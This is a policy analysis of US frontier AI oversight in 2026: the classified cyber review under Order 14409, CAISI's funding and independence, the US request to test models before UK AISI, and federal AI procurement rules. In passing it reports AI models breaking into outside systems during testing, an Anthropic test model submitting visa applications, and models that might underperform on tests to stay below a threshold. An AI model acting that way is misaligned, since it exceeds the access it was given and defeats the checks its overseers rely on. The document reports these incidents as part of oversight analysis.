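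Limiting the review to 30 days makes the test less thorough. CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run freely, so 30 days is workable but leaves little room for problems with access or elicitation. Officials could have avoided much of this trade-off by letting trusted partners start using a model while the government was still testing it. A longer review would then have delayed only the public release.

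### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and design the voluntary framework with developers. The agencies finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but the White House had not released it by September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question was a practical concern after the White House's September request to withhold new models from UK AISI.

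The order doesn't require this secrecy. It calls for a "classified" benchmarking process but doesn't describe the framework as classified. The framework would presumably contain ordinary procedural rules, such as whom to contact and how to protect a developer's secrets.

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the companies that had read the rules were large ones and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. A small company whose models are far below the threshold probably loses little by not seeing the rules, but one nearing the threshold has a stronger complaint, since its larger rivals can plan their launch dates and security arrangements around rules it hasn't seen.

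American open-weight models may not need a review. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote in August that the guidelines reportedly exempted them. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the order, because a developer can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them. The exemption could help American open-weight developers keep market share against Chinese competitors that face no American review, but it doesn't help hospitals that have to patch their systems.

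Chinese models fall outside the scheme too. Newsday describes the cancelled May directive as a voluntary collaboration with companies based in the United States, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. If the reported exemption for open models is correct, the review covers almost only closed American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on one of UK AISI's harder cyber ranges, would have avoided review because it is both Chinese and open.

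It is unclear whether any model has completed the review. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The best evidence that reviews are happening is indirect. The September request about UK AISI would have made little sense unless American agencies expected to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models first. Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that developers were taking it seriously. None of this shows whether the NSA director has designated a particular model, how long officials had it, or whether they asked for changes.

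### Measuring computation or capability

Biden's order covers models based on what went into them, while Trump's covers them based on what they can do.

A compute threshold is easy to apply because the developer can calculate the compute before training starts, and officials can check the figure against records of the chips used. A model can't get under the threshold by underperforming on tests. The government can also learn about a training run early enough to ask about safety during training, which is when OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face.

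Training computation is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with less than 4 × 10²⁴. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the newer model. It would also miss improvements made after training, such as better tools or a larger token budget, which can greatly increase a model's hacking ability. Some models above the threshold would be poor at hacking and wouldn't need review for this purpose.

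The NSA's approach avoids these problems by testing for the ability that officials fear. But it works only once there is a model to test, and the result depends on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities. Suppose the NSA counted a model as covered if it completed a particular cyber range in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would qualify 37% of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% would fail to qualify 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors but take up more of the review.

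A capability threshold also needs regular revision. If the NSA had set it at the level of Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have reached it within months. Delaying another closed model of the same ability would then protect very few people. The order directs officials to "maintain" the benchmark, which gives them room to raise the threshold. But they might have reason to leave it unchanged if most potential victims remain unprotected.

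The two measures would work better together: a compute threshold could determine which developers have to notify the government, and a capability test could determine what happens next. Order 14409 doesn't require this notification. A developer has to suspect that its model is dangerous and then choose to approach the government, so the scheme is weakest with careless companies. The Congressional Research Service identified related gaps that would arise if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly.

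### What the government needs to keep secret

The government has good reasons to classify the test tasks. The tasks may be based on attack methods that the NSA uses or has seen other governments use. If the tasks were published, developers could also train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores worthless. A company that knew exactly where the threshold was might release a model that scored just below it.

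Keeping the threshold itself secret does more harm. Tech Policy Press lists the classified threshold among the order's gaps in transparency and accountability. Without knowing it, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set it too high or applies it equally to companies the president likes and those he doesn't. Independent researchers, who have found many mistakes in public benchmarks, can't check the method for errors either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs based on trust in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. The same reasoning applies to a government's verdict on a model.

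The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish a description of the threshold, for example that a covered model can complete an attack that would take an expert 20 hours on a network with basic defences. UK AISI similarly describes its cyber ranges and reports models' results without releasing everything needed to rebuild the tests. A public description would help some developers stay just below the threshold, but they would have to do so without seeing the tasks, which the NSA could change at any time. That risk seems modest compared with the benefit of rules that smaller companies can plan around, and there is even less reason to keep the framework's procedures secret.

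### The September accord and its deadlines

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after incidents in which developers' own models got into outside systems during testing. The accord deals with a different weakness from the 30-day review, which concerns what a finished model could help an attacker do.

Its subject matter is therefore broader. The controls must cover biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and they apply to a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in training and in use. Mascellino reports that companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, and that they agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the text's other title, the "Joint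 Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not this text.

The companies and the Super Intelligence Force did not agree on dates for the accord until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement, which names SpaceX, the owner of xAI, in place of xAI.

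| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The main difficulty with the 2023 commitments was checking whether a company had acted. The dates make this easier, but they help much less in judging how well it has acted. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December, but no date has been set for the auditor to finish, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. They have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

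### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members. Trump told the Force to deal with religious organisations, consumers and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

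The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as the security of computers and essential services, biological and other dual-use technology, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. The last two go well beyond the cyber threshold in Order 14409, so the report could lead to a wider review. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

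Michael's task may matter more in the short term. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that he is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes.

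The accord contains no penalty to back up that warning, and Trump gave the Force no regulatory powers of its own, though its members have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might bring a similar case against a developer that advertised outside audits but never commissioned any. Enforcing a safety promise this way would be slow and would depend on someone finding out that the developer had broken it.

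## Funding, independence and publication at the testing bodies

The testing agreements and the 30-day review depend on the government staff who run the tests. These staff need the resources to test a model properly and the freedom to report what they find. Outsiders can judge their work only if some of it is public.

### Capacity, independence and openness

A testing body's capacity consists of its skilled staff, money, computing power and, for some work, security clearances. A body with little capacity runs fewer attempts and does weaker elicitation, so it is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

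Independence means that people with a stake in the result can't change it. Developers can pressure testers by withholding their next model, since access is voluntary. Politicians can do so by cutting the budget, replacing the director or holding back a report. A testing body may be well protected from developers and still be exposed to politicians.

Openness is the extent to which people outside the government and the company can see the results and enough of the method to check them.

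A testing body can find it hard to combine good funding, independence and publication. An intelligence agency has money, cleared staff and knowledge of real attacks, but it keeps most of its work secret. A standards institute publishes because others need to be able to use its methods, but it usually has a small budget. A developer that expects an embarrassing public report may be less willing to share its next model.

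The conflict between publishing test results and preventing their misuse is sharper in AI than in some older fields. The US road safety agency sets national standards and publishes its crash test results, which give criminals nothing useful, but a detailed report on how an AI model broke into a network might help them.

| Body | Capacity | Who can put pressure on it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
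| CAISI | About $10 million a year, a small expert staff | Developers, the Commerce Department, the White House | Reports on some models, few since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | About eight times CAISI's budget | Developers, British ministers, the US government | Regular reports on results and methods |
| NSA | A large classified budget, cleared staff | The president and the Defense Department | Almost nothing about its AI benchmark |

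### CAISI's money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and UK AISI's at almost six times that total. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80–90 million.

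If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. But UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. This is consistent with a staff shortage at CAISI, but the evidence is incomplete because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies or the government chose not to disclose.

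Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors legislation on CAISI, believes it needs close to $100 million a year. Even the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said it could use more resources, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer has reason to want competent testers, but it may also see a well-funded adviser with no power over releases as preferable to a regulator.

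### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent institute, NIST, became acting director while keeping his NIST post, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

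Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to explain the departures. His August letter (Khanna, 2026) says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him, so it doesn't settle whether Fall chose to leave.

A director who comes straight from a company that CAISI tests might go easy on former colleagues, or rival developers might suspect this and share less. A government can handle these risks with rules that apply to every director, such as requiring them to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. If Burns was removed over a quarrel with Anthropic, the removal made the centre less independent, because later directors would know that their jobs depended on the White House's opinion of particular companies.

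### The halt on public reports

In early June, a week after Trump signed Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. They acted amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause directly but said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

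Officials could defend a pause on security grounds. A report on a model's strengths could help an attacker choose which model to use, and CAISI's scores might reveal roughly where the NSA had set its classified threshold. However, UK AISI had published Mythos Preview's hacking test results in April, so much of this information was already available.

CAISI did publish at least two assessments after the halt, both of Chinese models:

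- On 17 July it released its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.
- On 23 July it released a joint assessment with UK AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it updated on 12 August.

Both reports also include results for American models. The GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview's scores by name. According to NIST, the Kimi K3 report found that the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Kimi K3 completed 17. In a test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, the American models wrote exploits that let an attacker run any code in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 wrote none of this kind.

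The security argument for the halt therefore explains officials' actions poorly. They allowed CAISI to publish how well American models could hack, as long as the report was about a Chinese model. A wish to avoid embarrassing American companies, or to show that China was behind, fits their actions better, although no official has given either reason.

The Kimi K3 assessment also shows what publication can achieve. It came out a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Companies therefore had a little time to learn that Kimi K3's safeguards would not stop it from writing exploits, and that it had taken over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts.

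Khanna also made a narrower complaint, citing reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 2025, listed censorship among the risks, but the key findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention it. The Kimi K3 report doesn't either, though that is weaker evidence because the report covered only a quick test of hacking ability.

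In November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

### The NSA or CAISI as the main tester

The halt was part of a dispute over which agency should test the most capable models. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought Order 14409 had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, and the *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

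The NSA is better equipped to judge a model's hacking ability because it can build tests from attack methods that are unsafe to publish. It can also compare the model with the agency's own tools, which would show whether the model adds anything to what a well-funded state can already do.

CAISI has worked with developers since 2024 and covers biological and chemical risks, which the order's cyber benchmark does not. It can also share its methods with academics and companies, who may find mistakes in them. It does not have the NSA's reason to keep newly discovered flaws secret.

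Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in late June to use both the NSA and CAISI. Budd (2026) called the NSA's expertise "critical" but wanted CAISI to keep testing and to publish its findings as far as possible. He argued that public findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. This is a sensible division of work, because the NSA could keep its attack methods secret while CAISI published results on less sensitive tasks. But it would work only if the White House let CAISI publish findings about American models too.

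### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

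The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether this was the October plan in practice or a step towards it.

The best argument for the move is that CAISI had little influence where it was. In June the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have run its own tests days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Testers who work beside those advisers might at least have their findings read before a decision is made. Supporters also hope the move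 will bring CAISI more prominence and money.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. The risk is greater because Cairncross is now involved in so many of the decisions. He helped order the publication halt, his office asked developers to keep models from British testers, and under the October plan he would supervise CAISI's senior staff. An official who has publicly backed a policy may not welcome a test result that makes it look mistaken.

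Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. It has still published unflattering results about American companies' models and about its own security failures. Moving CAISI's staff to the White House would be much less worrying if its director could publish without political approval.

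### The American request to test first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) says that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

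A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before developers shared the models with allies. According to Stan, the official added that the developers were American and that Washington had treated each new frontier model the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the request.

Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The company said that only a set of American organisations had access at first, and that it was working with the US government to include organisations from other countries as soon as possible. Kelly reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

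UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 but said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), published in City AM, reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both cases fit the American account, because the request was for a first look and OpenAI could have given the model to US agencies before passing it on. But even a first look can use up the time British testers need. If American agencies take 30 days and the developer then launches immediately, UK AISI gets the model no earlier than customers do.

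The security reason makes more sense for foreign companies than for UK AISI. A foreign company with early access might find flaws in American systems before their owners could repair them. UK AISI is the government tester of a close intelligence ally, and its staff had been handling unreleased American models for years. Its August incident, in which agents under test acted against real systems, gives some reason for caution, but the American official did not mention it.

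Withholding models from UK AISI could also leave Americans less safe. The institute has more money and staff than CAISI, and it has found flaws in American products that other government testers missed. American users benefit when developers fix those flaws. The immediate loss in September may have been smaller than it looks, because UK AISI was just resuming the cyber tests it had paused after the August incident.

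The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to call for international AI regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

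Anthropic later resumed sharing, and UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but one model isn't enough to show whether American agencies still test first. The episode showed how vulnerable Britain's testing is to decisions in Washington. Neither company was legally required to follow the request, but refusing would have been hard because the same administration had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier.

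### Bills to establish CAISI in law

The Commerce Department created CAISI, and a commerce secretary could close it without congressional approval. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give it a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

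The 16 June draft, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would affect each of CAISI's weaknesses differently.

| Subject | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Money | Up to $20 million a year for 2027–2032 |
| Staff | Special hiring and pay rules for at most 15 technical experts |
| Director | Appointed by the commerce secretary within three months |
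| Access to decisions | A place in White House discussions of AI policy, and the right to send assessments to the National Security Council |
| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations |
| Developers' information | Secret unless the developer agrees, and no government may use it to regulate the related activity |
| Legal powers | None to make or enforce rules |
| Duration | Five years |

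The $20 million is an authorisation, which sets a limit, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment at the committee's meeting to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer reports that a House rule was also an obstacle, because it barred bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI.

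The draft would protect CAISI's existence better than its independence. It sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal, so the White House could again remove a director after four days. It would let the director decide whether to publish, which would make an order like the one in June harder to defend. But a director who could be dismissed at any time might still decide that publication wasn't "appropriate".

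Developers will share more about their weaknesses if they know the confidentiality rule stops a regulator from using the information against them. But a developer could also try to use the rule to block an unfavourable report, by arguing that it reveals something the company provided. The draft doesn't make clear whether CAISI's own test results on an unreleased model would count as the developer's information.

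One useful provision would require CAISI to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the frontier systems it covers, including their capabilities. This would give smaller developers a public standard to plan around, which the NSA's classified threshold doesn't provide.

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop, it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would also have the centre license independent auditors of large developers. The bill would override state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In July, Transformer judged that this provision had all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress because most Democrats considered it too broad.

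Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth and safety findings can conflict with that. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study moving the centre elsewhere within Commerce. One alternative under discussion is the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with national security work, so CAISI could probably run larger and more sensitive tests there. But the department also keeps nuclear weapons secrets, and CAISI might publish even less than it does now if it adopted the department's habits of secrecy.

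## Purchasing rules as conditions on developers

CAISI can't make a developer change a model. Procurement gives officials more leverage, because an agency can refuse to pay until the developer accepts its terms.

### From an order to a contract

A purchasing rule begins as an instruction to officials. It binds a company only when the company signs a contract that contains it. The American rule on ideological neutrality took this route:

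1. In July 2025 Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14319, which calls truth-seeking and neutrality the "unbiased AI principles".
2. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies what to ask vendors for and directed them to revise their purchasing policies.
3. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause. It revised the draft in June and issued the final text at the end of September.
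4. From 19 October GSA's contracting officers had to put the clause into new contracts.
5. A vendor that signs such a contract owes the government the duties in the clause, and the agency can suspend or end the contract if the vendor breaks them.

The whole process took almost 15 months, during which the leading developers replaced their best models several times. GSA shortened it by issuing the clause as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's own purchasing regulation and takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. GSA can also rescind the clause without a rulemaking.

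An agency can end a contract "for cause" when the vendor has broken its terms. It can also end one "for convenience" even if the vendor is not at fault, but it must then normally pay for work already done. In both cases the vendor keeps its other customers.

### The product and the company

Most purchasing rules cover only what the government buys. If an agency wants a chatbot that cites its sources, the developer can build a version that does so and change nothing for its other customers.

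A few rules cover a contractor's conduct throughout its business. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965 and Trump revoked in January 2025, generally barred federal contractors from discriminating against any of their workers, including those who never worked on a federal contract. A comparable rule for AI might let agencies buy only from developers that give CAISI every frontier model before release. The rule would apply even to models the government never buys, so agencies could use it to oversee the developer and not only the products they purchase.

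A president might have trouble imposing a testing rule on contractors by executive order. Several courts blocked President Biden's 2021 requirement that contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they thought the purchasing statute did not authorize it. A testing rule is more closely connected to the quality of what the government buys, but the connection weakens for models that a developer sells only to others.

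Current American purchasing rules are nearly all about the product. In Executive Order 14319, Trump accepted that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

### The budget office's memoranda

OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025, neither of which applies to national security systems. One of them, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements are for "high-impact" systems, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, and must maintain suitable human oversight.

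In the memorandum, "pre-deployment testing" means that an agency tests whether a system does its job well enough before putting it to work, often long after the developer has released the model. A model could pass a test on sorting benefit claims and still be able to break into the agency's network.

M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts, and GSA issued its clause under that guidance, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor may not train its commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and must make it practical for the agency to switch to a competitor. Agencies should also prefer American AI. These terms protect the government as a customer, but a developer could meet all of them without testing whether its model can help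 someone make a biological weapon.

M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum on Order 14319, focuses on documents. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar description, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. Agencies can ask for more, including details of training and evaluations. Model cards often contain a developer's own safety results, so officials may learn something useful about a model's dangerous abilities. But a company that already publishes such documents needs to change little to comply.

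### What GSA's clause requires

GSA's clause matters because many agencies buy through GSA's contracts. It applies when the government buys a language model, or a product that has one as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), also from Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking.

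Under the October text, a vendor has to:

- use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and make sure it acknowledges uncertainty;
- report within seven days any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the output worse;
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours;
- provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles on request.

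The seven-day notice is the most useful of these for safety. If an update made a model more willing to help with hacking, its government customers should hear about it, although they might already have been using the updated version for days. The March draft would also have required reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before the old one was withdrawn. That would have helped agencies avoid disruption, but the public could have been using the new version during the same 30 days.

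The government may also run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. Officials could use this right to test offensive cyber capability, and could draw on CAISI's expertise through its agreement with GSA. But the clause doesn't require anyone to run such a test. Testers would also have the shallowest kind of access, because they would be examining a product already in use, probably with its filters on.

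GSA's drafts drew many objections. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, August 2026). GSA then removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments".

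Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries about the government's right to look for "unsolicited ideological content", which officials could use to reject a company over views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter text leaves less room for political misuse, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Both can be right, but another change gives more reason for McSherry's worry. The June draft let agencies suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The final clause lets them suspend it at any time, so officials need not identify a problem first.

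A vendor whose contract is terminated for cause may also have to pay decommissioning costs, which the clause caps at 25% of the value of the affected order.

### The any-lawful-use term

An any-lawful-use term lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. The March 2026 draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* contained one. Vendors would have granted an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and the AI system could not have refused requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the draft followed Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which had demanded use for "all lawful purposes".

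Suppose a developer forbids customers to use its model to write exploits, and an agency wants exploits to test its own network. Because the agency's purpose is lawful, GSA's draft term would have kept the developer from relying on its policy to stop the agency. But GSA did not ask vendors to retrain models or alter their weights. The term would therefore have overridden the written policy, and probably filters outside the model, while leaving in place any refusals trained into the model.

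A respectable argument for such terms is that elected governments and legislatures should decide what public officials may do, and that an agency can't plan its work around a policy that a company may rewrite next month. The main difficulty is that the law may not yet prohibit a new and dangerous use. A developer's safeguards also limit the damage when a criminal steals an official's password or an employee misuses an account. GSA's draft would have removed some of these safeguards without requiring the agency to replace them.

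GSA dropped the any-lawful-use term in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of the particular contract. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* confirms that GSA also removed the ban on policy-based refusals, and Will's account of the October text does not mention either provision returning. Individual agencies can still ask for such a term in their own negotiations, as the Defense Department did.

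### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three days after Order 14409. It covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. They must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines as follows:

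| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it when necessary |

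Safety researchers want much the same properties, but the memorandum is mainly about the government's control over its suppliers. Agencies must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A company also can't materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The military has reason to want this rule, since a supplier that switched off a system during an operation could get people killed. But the rule may also slow repairs. OpenAI took at most one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A developer that found a similar flaw in a military system might have to wait for approval before making a material change, and the memorandum sets no deadline for officials to answer.

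NSPM-11 contains no term requiring suppliers to allow any lawful use. Officials could argue that a model that refuses a lawful order has "prevented" its use, but the wording better fits a supplier cutting off access.

The memorandum requires testing. It gave the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence until 3 October, 120 days after Trump signed it, to submit standard test methods. The tests cover whether a system is secure, is dependable and works with other systems. They do not have to show what criminals could do with the public version of the same model. A military buyer may regard strong offensive cyber capability as a reason to buy.

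The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Defense Department lacked standardised, enforceable AI safety benchmarks. It proposes that vendors take part in benchmarking before the department awards a contract, and that the department's own staff attack the models to find weaknesses. To fund this work, it would add $10 million to an existing $10 million testing and research budget. The proposal would improve what the military buys, but it would not give the department a say over models that a developer sells elsewhere.

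The terminations section of NSPM-11 comes closest to a rule on companies' conduct. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year if it needs the company, but its head must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

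The phrase leaves unclear how many incidents make a pattern and whether conduct towards other customers counts. The policies concern availability, government control, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. A developer that released a dangerous model to the public without testing it would not clearly breach any of them. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements, which could make them more precise. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

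None of the American purchasing rules requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

| Rule | What the developer or vendor has to disclose | What it has to permit or change |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Information the agency needs to assess a high-impact use | Testing and human oversight of that use |
| M-25-22 | Enough for the agency to apply its contract terms | No training on government data without consent; data the agency can move elsewhere |
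| Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Usage policy, model card and, on request, more detail | A model that meets the two principles |
| GSA's clause, October 2026 | Harmful changes within seven days; violations within 72 hours | Government assessments, and suspension at any time |
| NSPM-11 | Material changes to systems that forces depend on | Government approval of those changes; no power to switch the system off |

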